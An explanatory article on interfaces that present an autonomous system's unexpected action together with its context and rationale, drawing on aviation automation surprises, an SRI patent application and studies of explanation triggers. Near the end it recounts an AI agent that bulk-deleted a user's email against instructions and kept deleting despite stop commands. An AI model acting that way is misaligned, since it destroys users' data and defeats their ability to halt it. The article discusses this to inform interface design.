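# User interfaces that show an unexpected autonomous action with its context and rationale

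## What an operator needs to know when a system acts unexpectedly

Self-driving cars, drones, robots, aircraft autopilots and AI agents that work on computers sometimes do things their operators do not expect. An operator is the person who supervises, works with or rides in such a system and may have to respond to what it does. An action is unexpected when it conflicts with what the operator predicted, and the operator then has to work out, often in a hurry, whether anything is wrong. A three-part display is a user interface for this situation. On the screen, it separates the action, its context (the facts about the world and the system that the decision depended on) and its rationale (the goal, rule, preference or comparison that led from those facts to the action).

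*Autonomous System Action Explanation* (Myers and Gervasio, 2020), a US patent application that the research institute SRI International filed in December 2018, gives a simple example of such a display. An autonomous vehicle is set to take the fastest route to a destination it has served before, and in the past that has been the same route each time. This time a distant accident is delaying traffic on the usual road, so the vehicle picks another route. The system detects the difference with its "reflection unit", a software component that keeps a running model of the vehicle's decisions. The interface then shows three window elements: the unexpected action (the change of route), the rationale (the alternate route is faster) and the context (the accident and the delays it is causing). It may also include a control with which the user approves or overrules the decision.

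The application gives no travel times, so the figures here are invented. On a clear day, the usual route takes 20 minutes and the alternative takes 25. The accident adds 15 minutes to the usual route, bringing it to 35, so the alternative saves 10. A passenger who has not heard about the accident sees the car choose a 25-minute drive over a 20-minute one. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a paper on agents that can account for their decisions, also describes the puzzled passenger, along with a commander whose military robot has dropped a high-priority goal to pursue another.

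The SRI drawing is only a proposal, and Myers and Gervasio report no test of the layout. The closest test is in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018), an earlier workshop paper with much of the same text. In mid-2017, Gervasio and colleagues showed four people snapshots of a fictional operation in which drones fought fires and rescued groups of survivors. In one condition, participants saw the drones' assignments and the state of the fires and groups, and could ask basic questions. In the other, they also got text pop-ups that explained certain decisions before anyone asked. All four found the pop-ups useful. However, the sample was very small, and the study compared having such explanations with not having them, so it did not test whether three windows work better than one sentence.

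The application also doesn't seem to have become a patent. Patent Leaderboard's pages for the inventors *Melinda Gervasio* and *Karen L. Myers* list their issued US patents, and none has this title. The closest is "Explaining behavior by autonomous devices", a March 2023 patent that names both of them and three colleagues. These lists make a grant unlikely, but they come from a third party, so they don't completely rule one out.

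### Automation surprise

Airline pilots had the passenger's problem decades earlier, when computers took over more of the flying and the aircraft sometimes did things crews had not asked for, or did not do things they thought they had asked for. Researchers called this automation surprise. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) is a chapter on the subject in a handbook of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a report for NASA, draws on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports. It defines an automation surprise as any situation in which what the automatic flight system does or fails to do surprises the crew.

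They also collected the questions that pilots asked when describing such incidents, which make a reasonable first specification for a display. A pilot who asks "What is it doing now?" needs to know the action. A pilot who asks "How did I get into this mode?" needs context, here the history of the machine's own settings (a mode is a configuration that changes how the system responds to the same input). A pilot who asks "Why did it do this?" needs the rationale. Pilots also wanted to know what the automation would do next and how to stop it, which an account of one past action doesn't fully answer.

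An automation surprise starts well before anyone notices it. For example, a pilot makes an entry that would suit a different mode, or the system changes mode by itself because of an earlier entry, its internal logic and the conditions its sensors detect. From then on, the crew is wrong about what the automation is doing. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally discovered this when the aircraft behaved oddly, such as by flying through the altitude at which they expected it to level off, rather than from the displays of the automation's state. By then there may be little time left to recover.

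On their account, the danger is greatest when three conditions meet: the system acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the crew's mental model has gaps, and the feedback about present and future behaviour is weak. A mental model is the operator's working idea of how the system behaves, used to predict its next action. An interface designer can do little about the first condition, since autonomous systems are meant to act on their own, but a display can help fill gaps in the mental model and improve the feedback.

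Feedback can be weak even when the data is available. Woods and Sarter distinguish data availability, which means only that a figure appears somewhere in the cockpit, from observability, which concerns the mental work needed to extract meaning from it. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, had already blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction for problems that others attributed to too much automation.

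The crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 shows how much the difference between available and observable information can matter. On 25 February 2009 the aircraft, a Boeing 737-800, crashed shortly before landing at Schiphol airport near Amsterdam, killing nine people and injuring 120 (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). During the approach the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read −8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, reduced power as though the aircraft were in the last phase of its landing. In its main conclusion, which Aviation Safety Network reproduces, the Board identifies the mode as "retard flare", in which the thrust of both engines falls to a minimum.

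Meanwhile the right autopilot, which took its data from the right altimeter, kept following the descent path. The speed dropped and the nose rose. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the way the approach unfolded hid the fact that the autothrottle had entered this mode, and the crew did not recognise the loss of speed until the stick shaker activated, shaking the control column to warn of an approaching stall. They did not carry out the recovery procedure properly, and the aircraft stalled.

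*Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), written for the Board, has one chapter titled "TK1951: an automation surprise" and another titled "Automation training and buggy mental models". The Flight Safety Foundation's account of the Board's final report lists other contributing circumstances, including that air traffic control brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway and that the crew did not follow standard procedures when the signs called for abandoning the approach. The altimeter had been giving erroneous readings since the climb out of Istanbul, according to SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009*, and investigators could not determine whether any of the pilots knew.

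The fault is easy to find when the event is separated into action, context and rationale. The action was a cut in thrust to idle, the context was a height reading of −8 feet, and the rationale was the rule that an aircraft about to touch down needs very little thrust. The rule was sound, but the height was false. The left flight display showed the reading, but apparently nothing showed the crew that it was connected to the engines. A message that put the reading and the thrust cut together would have shown the connection. It is unclear whether these pilots would have read it in time, given their high workload and an approach that was already going badly.

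### When the system is right and when it is wrong

There was a good reason for the car's detour, but the passenger didn't know it. The autothrottle was acting on bad data. In both cases the operator sees a machine do something strange, and can't tell from the behavior alone at that moment whether the cause is a good reason or bad data.

SRI became interested in explanation while Gervasio and colleagues were developing autonomous agents for mixed teams of humans and machines. When an agent suddenly turned away from its destination, they almost always suspected a fault first, then found on inspection that the agent had a good reason, such as an unexpected event or a higher-priority task. A screen that showed the agents' current plans helped somewhat, but it suited the agents' designers better than the people who would one day work alongside them. Gervasio and colleagues worry most about how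 such episodes affect trust, because people judge a computer's mistakes more harshly than a person's, and an operator who misreads a correct action will blame the system for a mistake it didn't make.

*Explanation Capabilities for Behavior-Based Robot Control*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, describes a study of people working remotely with an autonomous vehicle. Because they lacked contextual information, they were unsure how to interpret the data they collected, and this uncertainty introduced errors into the vehicle's command logic. The errors became more frequent as the vehicle gained autonomous capabilities. One conclusion was that such vehicles need a way to describe what action they choose and why.

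When a system is wrong, the interface should help the operator quickly see that the action rests on a mistake and do something about it, rather than reassure them. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the example of a car that brakes for no apparent reason and blocks an oncoming emergency vehicle, so that a person in the car may have to react within moments.

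A display has to serve both cases, and it cannot tell them apart in advance. The software that explains the action uses the same data as the software that selected it. If the altimeter reads −8 feet and nothing contradicts it, the explanation for cutting thrust will be fluent and complete. Sometimes a second sensor exposes the fault, as a comparison of the left and right altimeters might have done over Schiphol, but a designer cannot count on having one. Often the only independent check is the operator, who may have a view out of the window, a radio, or some memory of the road. The display therefore has to show information that the operator can check against what he or she already knows.

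The goal is usually called calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Accepting a system's action when it is wrong is called overreliance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a related habit, automation bias, in which people and organisations favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. Myers and Gervasio write mostly about the danger of too little trust. Their claims describe a system "for improving trust and collaboration", and they want users to feel confident that decisions are rational rather than the result of incorrect information or defects. That confidence is a reasonable aim for the detour, but it would have been misplaced over Schiphol. Explanations can raise trust in wrong actions as well as right ones.

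Some unexpected actions are correct by the system's settings but wrong by the operator's intention. New Electronics' *Implications for interface design when software and hardware disagree* recounts one such incident, in which a crew had missed an approach and were told to climb to 5,000 feet. The pilot set the autopilot for that height, then changed other settings during the climb. One change switched the autopilot from climbing to a given height to climbing at a constant speed. A light that announces the target altitude came on and stayed on as the aircraft climbed past it. "Five thousand ... oops … it didn't arm," the captain remarked, and the altitude alarms sounded near 5,500 feet. The crew lacked information about the autopilot rather than the aircraft's surroundings, so context has to cover the state of the system as well as the state of the world.

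Surprise is also an imperfect guide to when something needs explaining. The paper *Uncommon ground* argues that when people who generally trust a household robot ask it for an explanation, the likely reason is that it behaved differently from what they expected. Foster and Keane (2013) propose that the events people find surprising are the ones they find hard to explain. In their two experiments, participants rated the outcomes of short story scenarios and found little-known outcomes more surprising than familiar ones. The experiments used stories rather than machines, but the idea fits the detour well, since a passenger who has heard the traffic news can already explain it and feels no surprise. Because surprise depends on what the operator knows rather than on whether the system is right, an operator may not question a wrong action that looks ordinary, as seems to have happened with the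 cut in thrust.

Beyond an explanation of the immediate surprise, the operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. In a three-part display, the action element helps with perceiving. Context and rationale help with understanding, and if they improve the operator's mental model, they should also help with anticipating the next action. A display alone is not enough, because users cannot maintain awareness of a system's state passively, as the FAA, the US aviation regulator, warns in its design guidance on automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits an earlier version of this concern from a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. People who monitor automation need to be skilled, because otherwise they would not know what they were looking at or for. For example, a window that reads "height: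 −8 feet" is useful only to someone who knows what the height should be.

An operator's knowledge of a system is of limited use without some control over it. Woods and Sarter write that users who can see a machine's reasoning but cannot direct it may recognize what is wrong with its solution and still have no remedy except to take over manually. They consider the choice between fully automatic and fully manual control a poor form of cooperation, because the person either contributes nothing or takes over when the situation is already deteriorating. Gervasio and colleagues describe a less drastic intervention. If a firefighting drone signals in time that it will divert to a fast-growing fire, the supervisor can send it back to its original target and assign a different drone to the new one.

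### Telling context from rationale

Myers and Gervasio define context and rationale mainly by listing what each includes. Context is a summary of the information the system had and used, such as its fuel or power, nearby terrain, possible routes, or the location of a target. Rationale is what the system used to turn that information into a decision: rules, directives, requirements, user preferences, and criteria for planning routes or assigning roles.

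A sentence usually gives context if it makes a claim about the situation that someone can check, and rationale if it explains why that fact favours the action. "There is an accident on the usual road and it adds 15 minutes" is context, because a traffic report could show it to be false. "The vehicle takes whichever route needs the least time" is rationale. A traffic report could not show this to be false, but without it the accident does not favour any particular route. A vehicle instructed to cover the shortest distance might join the queue, while one carrying a news photographer might drive to the crash.

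The line in SRI's own rationale window saying that the alternative is faster is hard to classify. Anyone can check it with a stopwatch, so the test, strictly applied, would make it context. It belongs with the rationale because it compares the options and shows which measure the vehicle used to compare them. A stricter layout would put the three invented figures (20 minutes, 25 minutes and a delay of 15) under context, and keep the rule "take the least time" and the resulting comparison, 25 minutes against 35, under rationale. Doubtful cases depend on the sentence's role in the decision. The vehicle's settings therefore also belong with the rationale. Someone can look up whether the vehicle is set to save time, but that setting makes the delay matter to the decision.

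Myers and Gervasio do not consistently separate context from rationale. In their example, the context window includes both the accident and the conclusion that it has made the alternate route the best one. In one of their claims, the system presents a rare occurrence "as the rationale", although a rare occurrence is a fact about the situation. They also list conditions in the environment under rationale when they describe the reflection unit's records. The main claim requires only "at least one of" context and rationale. This breadth may suit a patent application, but a designer who followed the text exactly could end up with two windows showing much the same information.

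It is easy to confuse context with rationale because everyday answers to "why" mix the two freely. If you ask a friend why she took the back road, she might say there was a crash on the bridge. That answer gives only context, and you infer that she wanted to arrive soon. She might instead say she was in a hurry, which gives only the rationale and leaves you to guess at the state of the bridge. She could also give both by saying the back road was quicker because of the crash, and any of these answers would be acceptable.

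The sample messages in *Explanation to Avert Surprise* also leave part of the rationale unstated. "Aborting rescue mission because of engine fire" gives an action and a fact, and leaves implicit the obvious rule that a drone with a burning engine should give up its mission. "Entering no-fly zone to avoid dangerously high winds" combines a fact (the wind is high), a judgement against some limit (it is dangerously high) and a goal (avoiding the danger). It omits the comparison that must have decided the action, that the wind was a worse risk than breaking the no-fly order. A supervisor who had set the no-fly zone would probably want to see that comparison. In another message, a drone goes to Group 5 before Group 4 because the fire near Group 5 is growing faster than expected. Gervasio and colleagues offer this as an explanation that includes the rationale, but the stated reason is only a fact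 about the fire. The reader has to supply the principle that the group in greater danger comes first.

People manage well with mixed and partial answers, so there is some case for a display that gives them. An operator who already shares the system's goal needs only the missing fact, and Myers and Gervasio accept that "Diverting to rescue newly detected group" may be enough when the group is news to the user. Most passengers want to arrive soon, so the word "accident" would satisfy them. Google Maps, which Gervasio and colleagues cite as a precedent, suggests an unusual route with only the remark that it is the best option in current traffic.

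The argument for separate elements is stronger when something has gone wrong, because the remedy depends on which element is at fault. A supervisor with several drones in the air, or a crew on final approach, may have no time for the follow-up question that a conversation allows. The table shows four versions of the detour, all with invented numbers. In each, the vehicle leaves the usual road and displays the same rationale, that the alternative is faster.

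| What is actually the case | Usual route | Alternative | Where the fault lies | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accident adds 15 minutes | 35 min | 25 min | Nowhere; the passenger lacked a fact | Accept the detour |
| The road is clear again, but the vehicle's traffic data are old | 20 min | 25 min | Context | Reject the report of an accident and return to the usual road |
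| The accident adds 15 minutes, but the passenger has to collect a parcel on the usual road | 35 min | 25 min | Rationale: speed is the wrong goal for this trip | Change the goal |
| The accident adds 3 minutes, and the vehicle has that figure right | 23 min | 25 min | Rationale: the comparison is wrong | Overrule the choice and report a defect |

A passenger who sees only "taking a faster route" cannot tell these versions apart. If the display shows the accident separately, a passenger who has just heard that the road is clear can spot the old data. If it also shows the goal, the passenger with the parcel can see that the vehicle calculated correctly but for the wrong goal. The version with the three-minute delay is the hardest to catch because both the fact and the goal are sound. The passenger can catch it only if the display gives the times next to the claim that one route is faster,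 and must then redo the subtraction that the vehicle got wrong.

The table also depends on the rationale being faithful, meaning that the stated reason matches what actually determined the action. If the vehicle left the usual road for some other reason, and the software displayed "faster" because such messages normally contain that word, the passenger could check every figure and still look for the fault in the wrong place.

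## How the system decides which actions to explain

An operator would predict most of what an autonomous system does. For example, a car slows for a red light, and a drone flies towards the fire it was sent to put out. If the system explained all of these actions, the operator would struggle to find the few explanations that mattered.

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared constant and selective commentary in a simulated self-driving car. Forty-one people wearing virtual reality headsets rode as passengers while they watched the road or used a phone. On some rides, a recorded voice reported every scripted event as it happened. On the others, the voice spoke at once, spoke 20 seconds later or stayed silent, depending on what the researchers had chosen in advance for each combination of event and activity. Participants did not trust the selective voice more, but they rated it as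 more appropriate and much less of an interruption, perhaps partly because a passenger who is watching the road has already seen the pedestrian the car is stopping for.

Unneeded explanations can do other harm. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that explanations can stress users, add to their mental load and lower their trust by revealing flaws in software that had seemed flawless.

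A system that waits for questions avoids these problems, but it explains an action only after the operator has been surprised. By then the operator may have overruled a sound decision or lost track of another task. Some operators never ask. *When to explain* (Krause and Vossen, 2020) argues that an agent relying on direct questions would miss many moments that call for an explanation. In *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), people rated a robot system that predicted and explained its failures as more trustworthy and understandable than one that explained them afterwards.

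The system has to predict which actions will surprise its operator. An explanation it offers before the operator asks is called a proactive explanation, and the condition that sets it off is called a trigger. Gervasio and colleagues use triggers only for explanations that "reconcile" the operator to a broken expectation. They separate these from plain answers to questions such as "Where are you going?" and from messages that prepare a person to help, for example when a drone has little confidence in its best option.

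### Seven triggers

A full model of an operator's expectations would have to include that person's goals, knowledge and habits. Gervasio and colleagues instead use a shortcut they call expectation norms, which are what any sensible teammate with the same objectives would expect. They derive seven triggers for explanation from these norms and do not claim the list is complete.

| Trigger | What the operator expects | How software can detect the break | What the explanation must contain |
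|---|---|---|---|
| Historical deviation | The system will do what it did before in similar situations | Statistics from past logs, plus a model of which situations count as similar | An admission that the action is atypical, and the rationale |
| Unusual situation | Normal operation | The conditions behind the action are rarer than a set threshold | A description of the unusual situation |
| Limit of human knowledge | The system has the same information as the operator | The decision used information that the operator probably lacks | The missing information and the criteria for the decision |
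| Preference violation | The system will respect stated preferences | The chosen action breaks a recorded preference or directive | An admission of the violation, and the reason for it |
| Indistinguishable effects | The system will take the obvious option | Two options differ greatly as actions but hardly at all in outcome | The fact that the other option would do about as well |
| Plan deviation | The system will follow its plan, or at least keep heading for the same target | A significant change of direction or target | The new plan, plus the rationale if priorities have changed |
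| Indirect trajectory | The system will move towards a recognisable goal | The actual destination differs from the apparent one | The goal, and the reason for the indirect route |

Detecting a historical deviation depends on which past situations the software treats as similar to the current one. Suppose the car in SRI's example has taken the usual road on all 40 previous trips (an invented number). The detour is an outlier if the software compares today's trip with those 40. If it instead puts mornings with an accident in a separate category, it has no history to compare the detour with, and the trigger does not fire. The relevant history is also the operator's rather than the car's, because someone on a first ride doesn't expect a particular road.

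An unusual situation can surprise people even when the system always responds to it the same way. In one of the sample messages, a drone fights a fire while carrying civilians, which it would not normally do, because the fire is blocking the exit of another drone on a high-priority evacuation. The drone might do this every time such a situation arose, so its logs would show no deviation, but few supervisors would have seen it before.

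Limits of human knowledge are probably the hardest of these conditions to detect, because the software has to estimate what the operator does not know. It can record what has appeared on the operator's screen, but not what the operator heard on the radio. Preference violations are easier to detect, at least when somebody has written the preference down. Myers and Gervasio name resource limits, deadlines and physical restrictions as reasons a system might have to violate a preference. Their claims also cover preferences held by the developer or the system itself. An operator who has never heard of those preferences has no reason to be surprised when the system violates them, so a trigger that fires on every violation would sometimes explain something nobody had noticed.

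When two actions would have indistinguishable effects, there is little to justify in choosing one over the other. A drone that puts out Fire 47 before Fire 32 might report that the reverse order would work just as well. This tells a supervisor who would have started with Fire 32 that nothing is wrong and that changing the order would do no harm.

If the operator has never seen a plan, the software can identify plan deviations by assuming that people expect the current motion to continue, for example that a drone flying north towards a fire will keep flying north. An indirect trajectory may be unexpected even when the drone doesn't change course. A drone that has to collect equipment from a depot appears to be heading nowhere useful from takeoff until a message explains why it is going there.

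One action can set off several triggers. The detour departs from past behaviour, relies on traffic information that the passenger lacks, and also counts as an unusual situation if accidents on that road are rare. The table lists somewhat different content for each trigger, but a three-part display has room for all of it.

All seven triggers depend on the system's own records, and false records can stop them from firing. On the Turkish Airlines flight, for example, the cut in thrust matched what the autothrottle does at the end of every landing. A detector that relied on the faulty altimeter would have classified the cut as neither rare nor a departure from past behaviour, so it would probably not have triggered an explanation.

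### Whether people want explanations in these cases

The questions asked by the four participants in the firefighting-drone study showed Gervasio and colleagues that all four wanted to know the overall plan and the drones' priorities. Participants also expected the drones to deal with every fire and every group of survivors, and strongly preferred saving people first. A supervisor could therefore be surprised that a group was left waiting even though no drone had done anything odd. This suggests a gap in the triggers, most of which look for odd actions rather than missing ones.

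One participant found the pop-ups most helpful for anything "counterintuitive" or that "represented a big change". Gervasio and colleagues regard the study as partial validation of their focus on proactive explanation. It can't support much more than that, because even if only half of all operators found such pop-ups useful, four people picked at random would all approve of them one time in 16. They also don't report measuring surprise or comparing triggers, so their results don't show which of the seven triggers are worth building.

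A larger study, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024), showed 186 participants 16 videos of robots and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. Judging by their titles, the videos covered success, error, inability, uncertainty, suboptimal behaviour, violations of social norms and unforeseen circumstances. Explaining why the robot acted as it did was one of the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded. Other responses, such as apologising or asking for help, suited far fewer situations.

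These results support the general idea of explaining departures from the normal, and some of the situations match the triggers closely. Unforeseen circumstances resemble unusual situations, and a suboptimal path resembles an indirect trajectory. But no trigger is specific to social norms. A robot that interrupts a conversation or stands too close to someone may be following its plan exactly, and no trigger would apply unless its designers had recorded such norms as preferences. The errors also fit poorly, because Gervasio and colleagues mostly consider agents that have good reasons for their actions.

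Relying on what people say they want is risky, though. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. The six conditions varied in how much the robot's movements revealed about the cause and whether it shook its head. Participants wanted an explanation in all six, so their answers would not help a designer decide when to leave one out. Deters and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality" behind such answers, in which people accept an offered explanation because they see no downside.

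For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), 100 participants came up with their own questions for household robots, 1,893 in total, and rated how important each one was. They gave the highest ratings to questions about how the robot would handle difficult situations and how it made sure its actions were correct. Why-questions had the second-lowest average importance of 12 categories. This doesn't quite contradict the 2024 result, because most of the new study's videos came from demonstrations of robots doing household tasks, and only a few of its written scenarios described a failure. People watching a robot fold clothes successfully have little reason to ask why. The finding does count against explaining routine actions, and it suggests that a display should also answer operators' questions other than "why".

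### From a trigger to a yes or no

A trigger such as "rare situation" needs a rule for how rare the situation must be. Myers and Gervasio use classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, to decide this. Each classifier handles one kind of surprise. It takes an action, along with the context and rationale from the reflection unit's running model, and assesses how surprising the action is. Engineers can write a classifier by hand as a set of rules or train one on examples, such as a decision tree or a neural network.

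The judgement may be a plain yes or no, a grade from "very surprising" to "not at all", or a probability. It may also name the people likely to be surprised, for example novices but not experts. The system generates an explanation if the surprise is great enough, such as when its probability exceeds a threshold. Myers and Gervasio do not specify a threshold or describe where the training examples would come from. The source of the examples is a serious practical question because somebody has to find out which actions surprised real operators.

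They suggest two other measures that need no such examples. When a system fills roles in a team plan, it can calculate how far its choice falls short of the best available resource, on the assumption that a worse choice is more likely to puzzle people. When a system has learned by trial and error, the software can slightly alter a planned path and look for points where a small change of action leads to a very different outcome. This second measure seems better at finding important decisions than surprising ones. For example, it could pick out a car braking at the edge of a cliff, which would not puzzle a passenger.

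A language model can also act as the classifier. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) presents a simulated car whose passenger can ask for fast driving, comfortable driving or a stop. One language model interprets the request, and another compares it with the car's action and the surrounding traffic conditions, including the speed limit, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the traffic lights and any pedestrians crossing. If the action conflicts with the request, a third model writes an explanation, which makes this a direct use of the preference-violation trigger. Braoui and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and find it most effective when safety rules delay or override a request. However, a conflict may not surprise the passenger, since someone who asked for speed can still see that the light is red.

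The right threshold depends on how much of the operator's time and attention is lost to an interruption and to an unexplained surprise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interruption takes 1 unit and an unexplained surprise takes 5. If *p* is the probability that an action will surprise the operator, explaining it always takes 1 unit, while staying silent takes 5 × *p* on average. The system should therefore explain the action when 5 × *p* is greater than 1, which means whenever *p* exceeds 0.2.

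More generally, the threshold is the harm done by an interruption divided by the harm the explanation would prevent. If an explanation removes only half the harm of a surprise, the benefit falls to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 0.4. For an action that might lead to a crash, the harm of an unexplained surprise could be 50, and the system should explain even when the probability of surprise is only 0.02. Circumstances can change both the threshold and the probability of surprise. Interrupting a passenger absorbed in a film does more harm than interrupting one watching the road, but the passenger watching the film is also more likely to be surprised when the car stops.

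Even a good detector will trigger many unneeded explanations, because surprising actions are rare. Suppose a system takes 200 actions in a shift and 10 of them would surprise the operator. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80%, so it catches 8 of the 10. It also has a false-positive rate of 10%, so it wrongly flags 19 of the 190 ordinary actions. The operator receives 27 explanations but needs only 8 of them. The comparison below applies the same penalties as before to the detector and the simpler policies.

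| Policy | Explanations | Surprises left unexplained | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Explain nothing | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Use the detector | 27 | 2 | 37 |

Explaining everything is by far the worst choice. The detector does slightly better than explaining nothing, but it loses that advantage if its false-positive rate rises to about 17%. Halving the false-positive rate to 5% would help slightly more than eliminating every miss. It would lower the penalty to 27.5, whereas catching all ten surprises with the false-positive rate still at 10% would lower it to 29.

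The calculation counts every interruption as equally harmful. This may overrate the detector, because an operator who finds that 19 of 27 explanations are unneeded might stop reading all of them, including the 8 that matter.

### Learning what the operator expects

The triggers rely on what people in general would expect, but an operator's expectations change as they get used to a system. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) proposes a simple way to account for these changes. Belief-desire-intention robots choose their actions using explicit records of their beliefs, goals and adopted plans. In the paper's example, a user asks a robot to clear used cups from a table and load them into the dishwasher. The user expects the robot to go to the table first because it is closer, but the robot goes to the dishwasher first because the door is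 closed and it cannot open the door with its hands full.

Wang and colleagues assume that people learn which actions normally follow one another. For each action *a*, the robot keeps a set *N*(*a*) of the actions that the user expects to come next. When it adopts a plan consisting of the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, Algorithm 1 goes through the plan in order:

1. Take an action *aᵢ* and the action after it, *aᵢ*₊₁.
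2. Check whether *aᵢ*₊₁ is in the expected set *N*(*aᵢ*).
3. If it is, move on to the next pair.
4. If it is not, mark *aᵢ*₊₁ for explanation, add it to *N*(*aᵢ*) and move on.

In a simplified version of the kitchen task, the robot plans to leave its charger, drive to the dishwasher and open the door. After "leave charger", the user's set contains only "drive to table". "Drive to dishwasher" is missing, so the algorithm marks it for explanation and adds it to the set. If the set for "drive to dishwasher" already contains "open door", that action needs no explanation. The next time the robot leaves its charger and drives to the dishwasher, it gives no explanation.

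If all the sets are empty at first, the robot explains every new pair of actions once, so it could give many explanations on the first day. Designers can fill the sets beforehand with common pairs, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different people. For example, the person who ordered the robot to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there, but someone else in the house may not.

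The method takes little computation, is easy to inspect, and targets surprising actions, which were associated in the paper's own survey with wanting an explanation. A serious weakness is that once the robot has explained a pair of actions, the algorithm treats that pair as expected from then on, whatever the circumstances. Suppose the robot explains on Monday that it is going to the dishwasher first because the door is closed. On Friday the door is open, but the robot goes there first again because it has detected a leak. It gives no explanation because the pair already counts as expected, and the user, remembering Monday, assumes that it is going to open the door. The algorithm misses the change because it never checks the reason for an action. Stange and Kopp stress in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* that detecting a need for explanation depends strongly on the context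 of the behaviour.

One possible fix is to store the circumstances along with the pair, so that "leave charger, drive to dishwasher, door closed" counts as expected but the same actions with a leak do not. This would produce more explanations. For a hypothetical robot with 20 unfamiliar pairs of actions, each of which can occur in 5 different circumstances, the maximum would rise from 20 explanations to 100. A designer could reduce this number by storing only the facts that affected the choice. Even then, if a faulty sensor recorded an open door as closed, the circumstances would match Monday's and the robot would not explain a pointless trip.

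The order of operations causes two smaller problems. The algorithm adds pairs to the expected sets when the robot adopts a plan, before the robot has explained anything to the user. If the robot then abandons the plan, it will treat the unexplained pairs as familiar. The loop also never tests the first action in a plan, because no action comes before it. If the drive to the dishwasher opens its own sub-plan, as the example seems to imply, the algorithm as printed would miss the action that confused the user. Both problems look easy to fix. The robot could update the set only after it has delivered an explanation, and it could compare the first action of each plan with the last action of the previous plan.

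Wang and colleagues built a working prototype in Jason, a programming platform for agents of this type. The prototype uses a predefined list of expected behaviour and does not appear to learn from experience. They have not yet tried the method on a physical robot. How quickly real users come to expect a pair of actions after hearing one explanation is still unknown.

### Looking for signs of surprise in the operator

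The methods described so far infer surprise from what the system does. Software can also monitor the operator's behaviour, which helps when the system's own records are wrong. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people about times when they had needed an explanation from everyday software, and what they had done and felt. They compiled the answers into a catalogue of 17 signs in users' behaviour, 8 kinds of system event, and 14 emotions and physical reactions. The signs often depend on repetition. For example, a user who enters the wrong password once has probably mistyped it, but may need help after several wrong attempts. A drone supervisor who keeps reopening the same drone's status page might be showing a similar sign, although the catalogue covers ordinary software and relies on people's memories of using it.

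Gaze is a faster signal. In *Predicting When and What to Explain From Multimodal Eye Tracking*, Wachowiak, Tisnikar and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes while they cooked with an artificial agent in a virtual kitchen. Gaze patterns differed depending on whether the person was confused, the agent was making an error or the two were working together successfully. The best classifiers used 3-to-5-second stretches of data and relied more on gaze than on task information.

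A system that reacts to gaze cannot prevent the surprise, because it responds only once the operator is confused. It can still respond before the operator can put a question into words. A response within a few seconds may be fast enough in a kitchen, but perhaps not during an aircraft's final approach. Records of when people looked confused could also provide the training examples that Myers and Gervasio's classifiers need. If passengers' gaze repeatedly showed confusion just after a certain kind of lane change, the system could learn to explain the next one in advance.

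## Showing what the system did and the facts it acted on

Once a trigger fires, the software has to fill in the display's three elements. It should start with the action, because facts and reasons mean little until the operator knows which action they belong to. For the detour, "Rerouted" would be accurate, but the passenger still wouldn't know which road the car was taking, whether it had already turned off, or whether there was still time to object.

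### What the action statement contains

A complete statement gives the system's action and the one the operator probably expected. It also gives whether the system's action is planned, under way or finished, what it affects, and whether anyone can undo it. With invented details, the car's statement might read: "Taking Mill Lane instead of Station Road. Turned off two minutes ago. Arrival at 8:25. Next chance to turn back in one minute."

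The display should include the action the passenger expected. Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* draws on social science research which finds that people tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another, often without naming the other. If the display names the expected action, the passenger can see which question the explanation answers and whether the software has guessed their expectation wrong. Most triggers supply this alternative. For example, a historical deviation supplies the usual road, and a plan deviation supplies the old plan. Eye tracking does not, because it can detect that a passenger is confused but not what the passenger expected.

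An operator can reject a planned action or interrupt one under way, but can only repair a finished one. Myers and Gervasio accordingly separate explanations of planning decisions before execution, of deviations during execution, and of past actions in a later review. The status label must also stay accurate after the operator responds. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, recounts how a researcher at Meta asked OpenClaw, an AI agent with access to her email, to suggest deletions and take no action until she told it to. It began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she terminated the process by hand. An interface that switched to "Stopped" as soon as she sent a command would have made this worse. The interface should show "Stop requested" until the process has ended.

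One action can have several effects, and the operator may be able to undo only some of them. For example, a seller who cancels a sale cannot take back a home address that the buyer has already read. A single label such as "reversible" would hide this difference, so the display should show whether each effect that matters can be undone.

### How much detail to show

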